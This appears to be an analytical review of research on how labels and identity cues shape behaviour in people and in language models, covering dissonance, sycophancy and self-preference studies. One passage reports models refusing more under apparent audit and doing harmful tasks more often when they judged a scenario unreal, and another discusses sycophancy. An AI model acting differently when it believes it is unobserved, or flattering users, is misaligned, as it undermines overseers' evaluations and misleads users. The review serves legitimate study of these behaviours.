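A person who is told "you are honest" hears a description of themselves, learns what the speaker expects and starts thinking about honesty. Any of the three could change what the person does next.

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, separated the first two by giving the label to somebody other than the person it described. Their 108 participants were male students in groups of three. Two in each group competed in a reaction-time test and could take turns blasting each other with noise, at a level from 1 to 6. Beforehand, one player read a questionnaire that his opponent had supposedly filled in. It described either an insensitive, aggressive man who loved contact sports or a kind, passive one who wrote poetry. The opponent, whom the researchers call the target, never saw it.

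Of the players who expected a hostile opponent, 61% used noise levels that averaged in the upper range, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle one. The targets responded in kind, so men who had been labeled hostile without knowing it became more hostile. An expectation can therefore change a person's behavior by changing how others treat that person, without changing the person's self-image. The same could happen in a classroom if teachers believe the labels they give students.

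Each target then played the third man, who knew nothing about him. The experimenter had encouraged some targets to see their own use of noise as a result of the type of person they were, and others to see it as a response to how the opponent behaved. Among targets whose first opponent had expected hostility, only those in the first group stayed hostile.

Snyder and Swann conclude that behavior spreads to new situations when people see it as part of their character. But part of the result has a simpler explanation. The experimenter had advised one set of men to find a strategy that suited their own personality and the other set to adapt to their opponent. Whatever they thought of themselves, men who followed the first advice would keep their strategy against a new opponent, and men who followed the second would change it. The groups were also small, with 36 trios divided among four conditions,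 or nine in each.

Kraut's experiment also offers a different test of whether labels work by making people care more about approval. The man who collected for multiple sclerosis sometimes presented himself as a committed volunteer and sometimes as an office worker whose employer had sent him out. If labels work this way, they should have a larger effect on giving to the volunteer, who would presumably be more pleased by a gift. All groups gave more to the volunteer, but the label made no reliable difference to how much more. This is weak evidence against the approval explanation, because people may have given to the volunteer for other reasons, such as a better sales pitch. The design does rule out the possibility that householders gave to please the woman who had praised them, since she was no longer there.

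Researchers can test whether labels change self-image by asking people how they see themselves. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, studied a sales technique in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a big one. The small request was to sign a petition about homelessness. The researchers then told some participants that they were helpful people and paid others $1 for signing. Two days later, they asked everyone to work on a food drive. Labeled participants rated themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often than participants who had heard no label. Paid participants rated themselves as less altruistic and volunteered less often than unpaid signers.

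Burger and Caldwell's statistical analysis suggests that the changes in self-image led to the changes in volunteering. But the experimenters could not assign self-images at random, as they did the labels and the dollars, so something else, such as liking the experimenter, might have raised both the self-ratings and the willingness to help. In two other experiments on the same sales technique, approval for a small favor made people rate themselves as more helpful, but the ratings did not predict who agreed to the larger request.

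If labels work through self-image, they should work best on people who consult their self-image when deciding what to do. Guadagno and Burger (2007), in *Self-concept clarity and responsiveness to false feedback*, looked for such people by asking students to place themselves on a percentile scale for traits like helpfulness, and then to mark the range in which they were sure they fell. A narrow range indicated a clear self-concept.

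In one experiment, some students received bogus personality test results that put them in the 85th percentile for helpfulness. On their way out, they passed a woman who dropped ten pamphlets. In another experiment, the test identified honesty as the student's main attribute, and a staff member then offered the student two course credits for a session worth only one. The experimenters counted students as honest if they corrected the mistake or expressed doubt about it. In both experiments, the label made a statistically significant difference only among students with a clear self-concept.

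This evidence for the self-image explanation rests on a common statistical error. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another do not prove that the groups differ. The direct test of that difference was not significant in either experiment, although it came fairly close for honesty. The reported sample sizes also don't quite match. According to the paper, the analysis used only the top and bottom 40% of scores, but the comparisons in the first experiment cover all 100 students.

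A third experiment measured self-ratings instead of behavior, because asking people how helpful they are might itself make them more helpful. The difference between the groups just reached significance (p = 0.05). Students with a clear self-concept rated themselves as more helpful after the label, and the others did not. The paper's evidence about how people see themselves is therefore stronger than its evidence about how they behave.

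Guadagno and Burger admit that their labels may only have reminded students of helpfulness or honesty. They doubt it, because they see no reason why reminders would work better on people with a clear self-concept. As a better test, they propose telling some participants that they are *not* honest. If labels work only as reminders, this one should also make people more honest, since it brings the same subject to mind.

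Other experiments contain rough versions of that test. Kraut's uncharitable label mentioned charity as plainly as the flattering one, but it didn't increase donations. In Study 1 by Cornelissen and colleagues, some distracted students read a plea for green shopping with tips on recycling. They made 2.56 green choices on average, compared with 3.67 for distracted students who read the label. If a reminder of the environment were enough, the plea should have worked at least as well. These results don't exclude a narrower kind of reminding, in which words like "competitive" or "uncharitable" bring the corresponding behavior to mind without anyone drawing a conclusion about themselves.

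The evidence against simple reminding is therefore better than the evidence for any single alternative. The noise experiment indicates that other people's expectations can be enough to produce an effect, but they can't explain the results for the students in cubicles. Self-image is the most natural explanation for effects that appear a week later with a new person, though no experiment here has cleanly shown that the label changed people's self-image and that this change then affected their behavior.

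### The replication record

Psychologists have repeated the general result many times with different labels, but they have been less thorough about repeating the same experiment with enough people. Kraut's main comparison was between 37 labeled donors and 62 unlabeled ones. An experimenter would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one he found (62% versus 47%). Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, and journals are more likely to publish them than those that find nothing.

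In a disputed 2011 study, Christopher Bryan and colleagues asked some people survey questions about *being a voter* in the coming election and asked others the same questions about *voting*. They reported that turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among those who had read the noun. Their explanation was that the noun presents voting as a way to be a certain kind of person.

Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and in 2016 reported almost no difference between noun and verb. A short, ordinary message encouraging people to vote worked better than either. Bryan and his colleagues objected that the replication was run in primaries that interested few voters, so the chance to be a voter meant little. In 2019 they argued, using data from the dispute, that choices in designing and analyzing a replication can hide a real effect.

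The objection about primaries is reasonable, but it greatly narrows the original claim. An 11-point effect that vanishes in a less exciting election is not a dependable way to change behavior. The failed replication doesn't directly refute the labeling experiments, because the survey only offered people an identity they could take up and never told them that they *were* voters. But it shows how much a striking result from a small sample can shrink when someone repeats the experiment with thousands of people.

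The closest thing to a meta-analysis of labeling is Burger (1999), *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, which reviews experiments on following a small request with a large one. Burger concludes that several processes contribute, among them self-perception, a wish to be consistent, conformity and resentment of pressure. In most of these experiments the researcher never describes the participant, so the review cannot give an average effect for labels. But if agreeing to a small request, such as signing a petition, can influence people in several ways, being told "you are a generous person" probably can too.

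The longest that any of these experiments tracked a label's effect was several weeks, between the first and last tests in the 1975 study. That overstates how long the effect lasted without repetition, because the children heard the label repeatedly in between. Kraut's one to two weeks and the marble experiment's couple of weeks are cleaner measurements, since each followed labeling on a single occasion. The experiments with punch cards, pamphlets and televisions measured effects over minutes.

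### When the label contradicts the self-image

Most of these experimenters chose labels that people would be glad to accept. In 1982 William Swann and Craig Hill studied what happens when the label seems wrong. They recruited people who considered themselves dominant or submissive and had another person tell them how they came across, which for some was the opposite of what they believed. When these people had a chance to discredit the feedback by their behavior, they did so, and their opinion of themselves then changed very little. People without that chance changed their self-ratings more.

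Results from experiments in which participants can't answer back may not hold outside the laboratory, where people usually can. Guadagno and Burger left their students alone with a flattering test result for about three minutes, and a student who disagreed had nobody to argue with. A pupil whose teacher calls her messy can tidy her desk in front of the teacher, and once she has corrected the impression, she has less reason to change her view of herself.

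Two years later Swann and Robin Ely paired people who thought of themselves as extraverts or introverts with interviewers who expected the reverse. The interviewers' expectations came true only when the interviewer was confident and the other person was unsure. People who were sure of themselves behaved in line with their self-image, even with a confident interviewer.

This seems to conflict with the pamphlet and credit experiments, in which labels seemed to work better on people with a clear self-concept. The difference is probably whether the label fits. A clear self-image makes it easy to use a label that agrees with it and to reject one that doesn't, and most of Guadagno and Burger's students already thought of themselves as fairly helpful or honest. However, one of their results doesn't fit this explanation, because the label made the most difference to the students it described least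 well. Among students who rated themselves relatively low in honesty, 61% behaved honestly without the label and 85% with it. Among those who rated themselves high, the figures were 76% and 78%.

When people who are certain of themselves resist a label, that doesn't prove they have a motive to resist it. Anyone who weighs evidence sensibly will give a stranger's remark less weight if they have a lifetime of evidence against it. In the simulator formula, too, a label has little effect when the starting odds are high. But weighing evidence should not push anyone *away* from a label. If a man who thinks he is dominant hears that he seems submissive and then becomes more domineering, he is trying to correct somebody's opinion of him. Swann and Hill observed this kind of overcorrection, which is the most distinctive human evidence for the motive account and much more informative than resistance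 alone.

People may refuse a compliment because they want others to see them as they are, not necessarily because they want approval. Someone who knows he can't sing has a practical reason to deny that he is musical, because he might otherwise be asked to sing a solo. Ayduk et al., in *Consistency over flattery*, cite a 2010 meta-analysis in which people's judgments of whether feedback was accurate mostly followed their existing self-image, while their feelings about it mostly followed how flattering it was. They think the conclusion about feelings may be premature, because the earlier studies relied on what people said they felt.

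Researchers are still working out when contrary feedback changes how people see themselves. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024), in *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback*, describe previous findings as inconsistent and examine how the size of the gap between feedback and self-image matters. *I Think, Therefore I Change* (2025) links the change to reflection. Reflection had the opposite effect on the students with the televisions, whose label stopped affecting them once they had to think about it. But they were thinking about a recent choice, and they knew they had made it for a reason unrelated to the environment. A person who wonders whether she is as submissive as someone has just told her will search her memory more widely, and almost anyone who does this can find times they gave in that seem to support the label.

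## Tests of models for a need for consistency or approval

Psychologists often test people for a need for consistency by having them argue against their own opinions and then asking for those opinions again. The procedure needs only a written request and a few rating scales, so a language model can go through it too. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tried it in late 2024 on GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and reported the results in *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025).

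### Essays for and against Putin

The researchers asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words on Vladimir Putin, to use as study material. They told the model that it was free to present him as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had some essays of one kind and needed more of the other. In a control group, they asked for an essay on the normal distribution (the bell curve).

They then announced an unrelated task, telling the model to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions of Putin. They asked it to rate him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, impact on Russia, economic policies and vision. After each rating, they went back and replaced the question with the next one, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

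In the first study, of 150 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin rose after essays for him and fell by about the same amount after essays against him. The gap between the two groups was d = 3.8, meaning 3.8 times the typical spread of ratings within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. But Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, notes that repeated samples of one model vary far less than samples of different people. Asking GPT-4o 50 times is more like asking one person 50 times than asking 50 people. Because a small spread makes d large, comparing this result with human experiments is misleading. The shift is still substantial in raw points. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025).

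The second study tested whether choice mattered, using 900 conversations. Half the prompts offered the same nominal choice as before. The other half demanded a particular essay, with sentences like "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Ordered | Nominally chosen |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
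| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between essays for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The gap was 3.2 within-group standard deviations for ordered essays and 4.2 for chosen ones. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. Choice matters a great deal in people because someone who was ordered to write an essay can blame the order, but someone who chose to write it has to reconcile it with their own opinions. That requires some idea of "my choice" and "my opinion". The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has something that works like a human self, though they call it mimicry and don't suggest that the model is conscious.

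The paper also acknowledges that such a large effect from ordered essays is unusual in human experiments. It suggests a second cause, a "context window effect". After a text full of praise for Putin, a model that predicts text is more likely to produce further praise. The gap for ordered essays is about three quarters of the gap for chosen ones, so even on the paper's interpretation, most of the effect can be explained without a self.

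GPT-4o might simply have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for clarity and other qualities. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. The researchers got similar results with essays about Xi Jinping and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

But they concluded too quickly that the context could not explain the effect of choice. The context also includes whether the writer had a choice, and human readers take that into account. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judged what the writers really thought. They judged the writers of pro-Castro essays to be more favorable to him even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side, and the difference was larger when the writers had chosen. GPT-4o's ratings show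 the same pattern. A model that had learned to judge writers as people do would give such ratings without any need to be consistent.

The two prompts also differ in tone. Someone who insists on an essay sounds less reasonable than someone who explains that they have too few, and being ordered to write may have made GPT-4o more guarded. If so, it was guarded about both criticizing and praising Putin, because choice added nearly the same amount to the shift from the control group for both kinds of essay (0.29 and 0.27 standard deviations). A wish to please is a less likely explanation. Both prompts make it obvious which essay the researchers want, and "I insist" makes it more obvious, so a model trying to please them should have shifted at least as much when ordered to write.

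### The dispute over who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything that happens in a conversation with a model, including any effect of choice, works through the text in its context window, so the context window is not a rival explanation. They add that small changes in a prompt's wording or format can have large and puzzling effects, none of which requires a self.

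They also repeated the first Putin study, but had the model write the essay in some conversations and supplied it in the user's message in others. They did this in the ChatGPT interface, then through the API, and finally with the whole exchange in a single message, including who had written each part. In every version, the ratings moved in the essay's direction, whoever had written it.

This shows that the model's ratings can shift without it writing the essay, but writing may still make a difference. People can also change their minds after reading somebody else's essay, and psychologists don't take that as evidence against cognitive dissonance. To test for dissonance, researchers need to know whether writing an essay has a larger effect than reading it, and they can't tell that just from finding an effect in both groups. Cummins and colleagues also left the effect of choice unexplained,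 because they repeated only the study in which every prompt offered a choice.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had explicitly described the behavior as mimicry, not as a sign of sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence that authorship is irrelevant. If a model's own essay does affect its ratings more than a user's essay does, Cummins and colleagues were wrong about authorship. But this would not establish a need for consistency, since a model that only simulates people should show the same difference.

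A better experiment would adapt the comparison between the Assistant and Bob by having each write an essay, either by choice or under instruction. The model would then rate Putin itself and predict Bob's rating. If the model is only inferring opinions from essays, having a choice should affect both ratings about equally.

### Holding on to an earlier answer

Cummins and colleagues go too far when they say that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that a model treats an answer differently when it is presented as the model's own (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, 2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy, and gave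 a final answer. Its first answer was visible in half the cases and replaced with "xx" in the other half.

The model changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, the difference disappeared (33.2% and 31.3%). GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see.

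Kumaran and colleagues ruled out blind copying by the model. In a simpler task, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, and they sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, even though the text presented that answer as the model's own.

They attribute the main result to a drive for self-consistency. A simulator would behave much the same way, because in ordinary text people who have just given an answer usually repeat it, and another person's answer doesn't commit them to anything. But the result is evidence against the explanation that the model only weighs evidence about latitudes, because a different model of similar size should be about equally good at geography, so its answer should have had some influence too.

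The same experiment contains evidence against a strong need for consistency. Such a need should make a model discount advice that contradicts its answer, but Gemma gave that advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice reduced Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated accuracy justified, while advice that agreed had almost exactly the justified effect. When the answer was visible, contrary advice still had twice the justified effect, after adjusting for the extra confidence Gemma gained from seeing its answer.

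Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemma 3 also give special weight to answers presented as their own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 78 moral dilemmas. Each model gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented the dilemma again with a different position, which they attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. The position influenced the models more when it was presented as their own earlier answer than when it was attributed to the user or another AI.

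The models had never taken these positions, so they had no earlier answers of their own to stay consistent with. "Your previous answer was 2" is a false statement about the model, and it works rather like a label. People can also be misled about what they have said, so this doesn't exclude a humanlike motive. But it fits easily with the simulator account, because a false description of the speaker can change the model's prediction as much as a true one.

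Having written a draft doesn't seem to stop a model from correcting clear mistakes in it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing than a fresh model to accept corrections to their own drafts. A program had confirmed that each correction was right, and the models showed little or no extra reluctance. Models also don't always favor work labeled as their own. In an experiment described in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated one text 0.77 higher when the label attributed it to a rival.

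### Motives that researchers had to supply

GPT-4o's ratings shifted without any instructions about psychology. This seems to conflict with the Gemma 2 simulations by Matyas and colleagues, in which plain characters' attitudes hardly changed without the theory-based questions.

The way the software used these questions may explain the difference. In the version based on Festinger's theory, the model summarized the character's situation, listed three attitudes and three beliefs, and looked for contradictions. If the model found an important one, the software noted that the character felt discomfort. The model then suggested three ways to resolve the contradiction, by changing an attitude, a belief or a plan, and picked the most plausible. The software saved the result as a thought in the character's memory.

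If a character tells another participant that a boring task was fun, then resolves the contradiction by deciding that it was quite relaxing, that thought is in her memory when she later rates the task. Her rating may then rise for the same reason that GPT-4o's did after it wrote in praise of Putin, namely that the context contains a favorable opinion in her own voice. The plain characters had told the same lie but had no record of coming to believe it.

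The two experiments also differ in that GPT-4o answered as the Assistant, right after 600 words of argument, while Gemma 2 played invented people who told a short lie. The dissonance questions required the model to look for inner conflict, and its answers included conflicts that nobody had intended. In an early version, every character waited in the same café before going to the laboratory, and the model's answers described this as clashing with some of their personalities.

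In human studies, people who first affirm a value that is important to them change their attitudes much less, or not at all, supposedly because their self-image already feels secure. Matyas and colleagues reproduced this in their simulations with theory-based characters, and the same step would be worth adding to the Putin experiment. Having GPT-4o write about an important value before the essay should reduce the shift in its ratings if the shift protects a self-image, but should make little difference if the opinions in the essay are simply carrying over into its ratings.

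Another human effect that involves consistency was nearly absent when tested in a language model. People are more likely to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it, perhaps out of pride or fear of regret. In human studies, prior spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found that prior spending made no difference in nine of twelve versions of the experiment and a difference of less than two points in the others. But the prompts said that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the decision very easy.

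Kundu and Goswami (2025) report in *AI Through the Human Lens* that several models contradicted themselves when prompted about cognitive dissonance. This is weak evidence about the models' motives, because people who care about consistency contradict themselves too. Those people show their need for consistency in how they respond when someone points out the contradiction.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for motivated reasoning, in which people judge information so as to reach the conclusion they want. They used the materials from four political experiments. In one of these experiments, Americans read about an energy law and learned where the parties stood on it. The experimenters told some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and these participants followed their party more closely.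 Telling people this is much like labeling them, because it makes them think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans before they decide.

The models did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues calculated 22 correlations between a model's average answers and people's across an experiment's conditions. Only three were significantly positive, and the highest was 0.53. They couldn't calculate another 18 because the models left too many questions unanswered.

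Unlike the human participants, however, the models had no party to be loyal to, so a reminder of that identity could hardly motivate them. The researchers also gave some models demographic descriptions, but only in an experiment about politicized claims on fracking and nanotubes, where the descriptions did not change the researchers' conclusion. To test party loyalty, they would need to first make a model a convincing Republican and then ask it to justify being one.

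### How training teaches a model to please

The evidence that models try to please people is stronger, and much of it concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training on human ratings is a likely cause. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. According to *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, this training rewards "what gets people to click thumbs up" when a question has no checkable answer.

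Even a slight preference among raters for agreement can train a model to agree with users much more often. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time. A standard reward model scores the agreeable reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually also penalize the chat model for moving too far from its starting point. If the strength of this penalty is β, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that originally agreed half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training may stop well short of the best trade-off.

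None of this requires the model to want approval when it talks to a user, because the ratings are in the past and the parameters no longer change. But people may also value approval partly because of past rewards. We can't tell from a habit's history whether it has become a motive, so we have to look at how it shows up in the model's behavior.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* argues that models can infer what a particular user would like and adjust their answers to suit. This takes the same skill as predicting a character, except that the model infers what the listener is like as well as the speaker. A user who seems to hope that ChatGPT has woken up may therefore be told that it has, while another user gets a dry explanation of how language models work.

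Sycophantic models also don't agree with everything. In another experiment by Wang and Koch, models read arguments for moral positions at various distances from their own. They closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the other position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. In 157 trials at the larger distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the position that the argument supported. If a model agreed just for the sake of agreeing, it should have moved all the way every time. But the models could have resisted because they weighed the arguments sensibly, and the same could be true of people who resist a label.

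Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's overreaction to criticism may also come from training on human ratings. But they note that sycophancy should make a model overvalue both agreement and disagreement, and Gemma overvalued only disagreement. The advice also came from another AI, so there was no user to flatter. They propose testing models without this training to see whether it causes the overreaction.

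### Recognized tests and imagined audiences

If approval matters to a model, it should behave better when it appears to be watched or judged. This is difficult to test because any mention of an audience also indicates what kind of situation the model is in. Bose cites research in which models that reason before answering refused more requests when they appeared to be under audit. They complied more when a request appeared hypothetical, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognized the situation as unreal.

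The extra refusals look like an attempt to impress an evaluator. But a model that cares only about consequences would be more willing to comply with a request that isn't real, because it can't hurt anybody. Accounts of audits in the training text presumably describe people being careful, so a simulator would predict more caution. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the stakes the same and change only who will read the answer.

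Bose's own experiments show that a model can answer differently when the prompt names the test. They are based on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third went along with the group. Bose gave three models the same kind of task. When the prompt called it an ordinary group task, they almost never conformed. When it said the model was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time, while the other two, both Llama models from Meta, still almost never did.

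In some of these answers, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct length of the line and then wrote that it would follow the group. It seems to have played the part expected of a participant in this experiment, and overdone it. Perhaps it was trying to give the experimenter the expected result, but it may also have treated the word "conformity" in the prompt as an instruction. Bose suggests giving the experiment the wrong name. If the model then showed the effect associated with that name, we would know that it was following the name rather than the task.

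The Putin experiments face the same problem, because their prompts closely follow the standard wording of dissonance experiments. Textbooks describe the procedure and its expected results in detail, and GPT-4o may have been trained on many such accounts. Steven Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that cognitive dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language the way group biases are. That may hold for ordinary language, but it doesn't rule out recall from textbooks. Bose has some evidence of such recall in another model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named Asch's experiment and described the model as agreeable, it conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook lines, but in only 4% when strings of made-up symbols replaced the lines.

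Models can also yield to a group without being told that this is expected. In the last experiment by Wang and Koch, a model gave its opinion on a moral dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself and then answered again. The more capable models held out against a majority but gave way when all three copies disagreed with them. One model became even firmer when one of the copies agreed with it, much as people do in Asch's experiments. But a moral dilemma has no obvious answer, unlike the line lengths that Asch's subjects judged, and three arguments on one side are more persuasive than two. The result may therefore reflect persuasion more than a wish to fit in.

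### Pleasing the user or living up to a label

A labeled model that is trying to please the user can easily be mistaken for one that is trying to live up to its label. Suppose a user tells a chatbot "you're so honest" and then asks a question. The user evidently likes honesty, so an honest answer would both please them and fit the label. If an experiment finds more honest answers after this remark, researchers can't tell from that result which of the two the model was trying to do.

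The label and the user's wishes therefore have to conflict. A deployer could put "You are an honest critic" in the system prompt, and a user could share a weak poem and say how much it means to them. A model that mainly wants to please this user will praise the poem, and one that tries to live up to the label will criticize it. Criticism alone would not prove that the model cares about its reputation, because the model might be obeying an implicit command from the deployer or playing an honest character. But praise would be evidence against a strong wish to deserve the label.

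A contrary label would be more revealing. If the user calls the model a born liar, a sycophantic model should agree or apologize. A person who wants to be seen as honest is more likely to protest, and may overcorrect, as people did in Swann and Hill's study. If a model overcorrected, it would be hard to explain that as a habit of agreeing with users. Researchers would have to check that the user didn't seem to want a denial, since a model trained to please might supply one.

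A test could also replace the person who gave the label. One user calls the model honest, then a second user takes over the conversation, makes it clear that they haven't read the earlier messages, and asks for a flattering lie. If the model adapts to whoever is present, it should tell the lie. Kraut's labeled donors, by contrast, still gave more when a different collector came to the door.

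## Prompts that tell a model who it is

Nobody seems to have run the 1975 classroom experiment on a language model. In such an experiment, one copy of the model would read that it is generous, another would read an order to be generous, and a third would read neither. Each would then get a chance to give something away. Existing experiments cover only parts of this design.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, came closest. They gave the model a label without telling it how to act, and they included a control. They used the dictator game, in which one player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The player was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. One prompt described it as a generous decision-maker, another changed a single word to describe it as selfish, and a neutral prompt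 described no character. On average, the model gave away 49.1% of the money when described as generous, 46.4% with the neutral prompt and 22.1% when described as selfish.

The flattering label raised Llama's giving by less than 3 percentage points, while the unflattering one lowered it by 24. In Kraut's experiment, only the flattering label had a reliable effect. The results probably differ because the householders he labeled uncharitable could hardly give less, while Llama had more room to drop. It already gave away nearly half, compared with an average of about 28% for people in this game.

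The simulator formula can explain these figures simply. If the labels select a purely generous and a purely selfish character, the neutral average matches a mixture of 90% generous and 10% selfish players, so a generous label can change only the remaining 10%. The averages can't confirm this explanation, because a single character who always gives slightly less than half would produce the same neutral average. The individual answers could confirm it, because about one neutral answer in ten should then look like a selfish player's.

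Zhang and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. They picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the two labels. When they ran the generous prompt but set the 328 of these features most active in multistep reasoning to their values under the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 points. Changing the features linked to emotional words had little effect, so the label probably doesn't work through anything like the good mood that could explain the punch card experiment.

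The difference between the labels also carried over to other games. The researchers turned it into an adjustment to the network's activity, which they could apply without any label in the prompt. In a game about trusting another player with money, the model invested 16.4% of its funds normally, 43.2% when adjusted in the generous direction and 2.8% when adjusted in the selfish one. Its answers to three arithmetic trick questions hardly changed. The word "generous" therefore engages something broader than a rule for dictator games. An order to be generous might engage the same thing, but the researchers didn't test one.

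Natarajan and colleagues wrote the kind of matched wordings that the full design needs, such as "You are an assistant that values honesty above all" and "Always tell the truth", but used them to train lie detectors. They supplied the model's reply themselves (for example, the start of a sentence about blue whales) and trained a simple classifier to detect from the network's internal activity whether the reply followed an honest or a dishonest prompt. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in how well 2,000 such detectors worked. The model didn't choose its own words in the training examples, so this result doesn't show whether either wording makes a model more honest. The researchers also didn't compare identity wordings with instructions.

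Some prompts combine a label with an instruction. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) describes a "virtue" prompt that calls the model "a thoughtful, empathetic person" and tells it to speak up if the group is heading in the wrong direction. If the model then speaks up, either the label or the instruction could be the cause.

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) proposes a design that avoids this problem by keeping the wording of the request fixed and putting the social framing in a separate sentence. In a labeling experiment, the request to divide the money would stay the same, and the sentence before it would be "You are generous", "Be generous" or something neutral. The experiment should also measure habits unrelated to generosity, since only the simulator account predicts that a label will change them.

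### Describing a trait and acting on it

A label can change how a model describes itself without changing much else. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve chat models personality questionnaires and behavioral tests. Prompting the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but did not detectably change their sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67). The researchers measured sycophancy by showing each model a moral dilemma twice, adding a user's contrary opinion the second time, and checking whether the model switched sides.

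The two coefficients may not be on the same scale, but the second is indistinguishable from zero. This fits poorly with the simulator account, since agreeable characters in books and on web pages tend to go along with other people. Perhaps the label selected an agreeable character that the models played badly, or perhaps the models treated the prompt as an instruction about how to describe themselves. Llama's selfish label did change its behavior, but the dictator game tests exactly the trait the label named.

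In general, the models' self-reports were poor guides to their behavior. Only about 24% of the links Han and colleagues tested between a reported trait and a behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction human studies would predict, compared with 50% by chance. In Burger and Caldwell's petition experiment, by contrast, people's self-ratings and their volunteering rose together. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to check whether a label has changed a model, though it may be a reasonable way to check whether one has changed a person's self-image.

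The same caution applies to labels about ability. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) reports that encouraging statements raised models' self-efficacy, or confidence in their own ability, and criticism lowered it. This resembles the study in which second graders heard that they were good at mathematics, but that study's evidence was the children's achievement, not their confidence.

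Asking a model about itself can also change what it does next. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had AI agents (models making decisions in a simulated setting) contribute to a shared pot over 20 rounds. In some runs, the researchers privately asked each agent after every round what others typically contributed and what one ought to contribute. The questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10, depending on the model. The agents' answers stayed in their context, where they could influence later decisions. An experimenter who wants to ask a labeled model how honest it is should therefore ask one copy and test the behavior of another.

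### A preference for the assigned name

A name is about the plainest label a model can receive, because it mentions no trait. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested the effect of names in 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model read a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and wrote one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. It scored 100% if it gave its own name all the pleasant words and its rival's name all the unpleasant ones, and 50% if it showed no overall preference.

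In their public apps, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. Through the API, where GPT-4o had no system prompt to identify it, it scored only 51% and 53%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it usually replied that it was based on Claude 2.0. They then added one line to the system prompt that named the model and its maker, correctly or incorrectly. The table shows how far each model favored its real name, or its real maker, over the alternative.

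| Model and comparison | Prompt gives the true name | Prompt gives the other name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Kingo | 92% | 0.1% |
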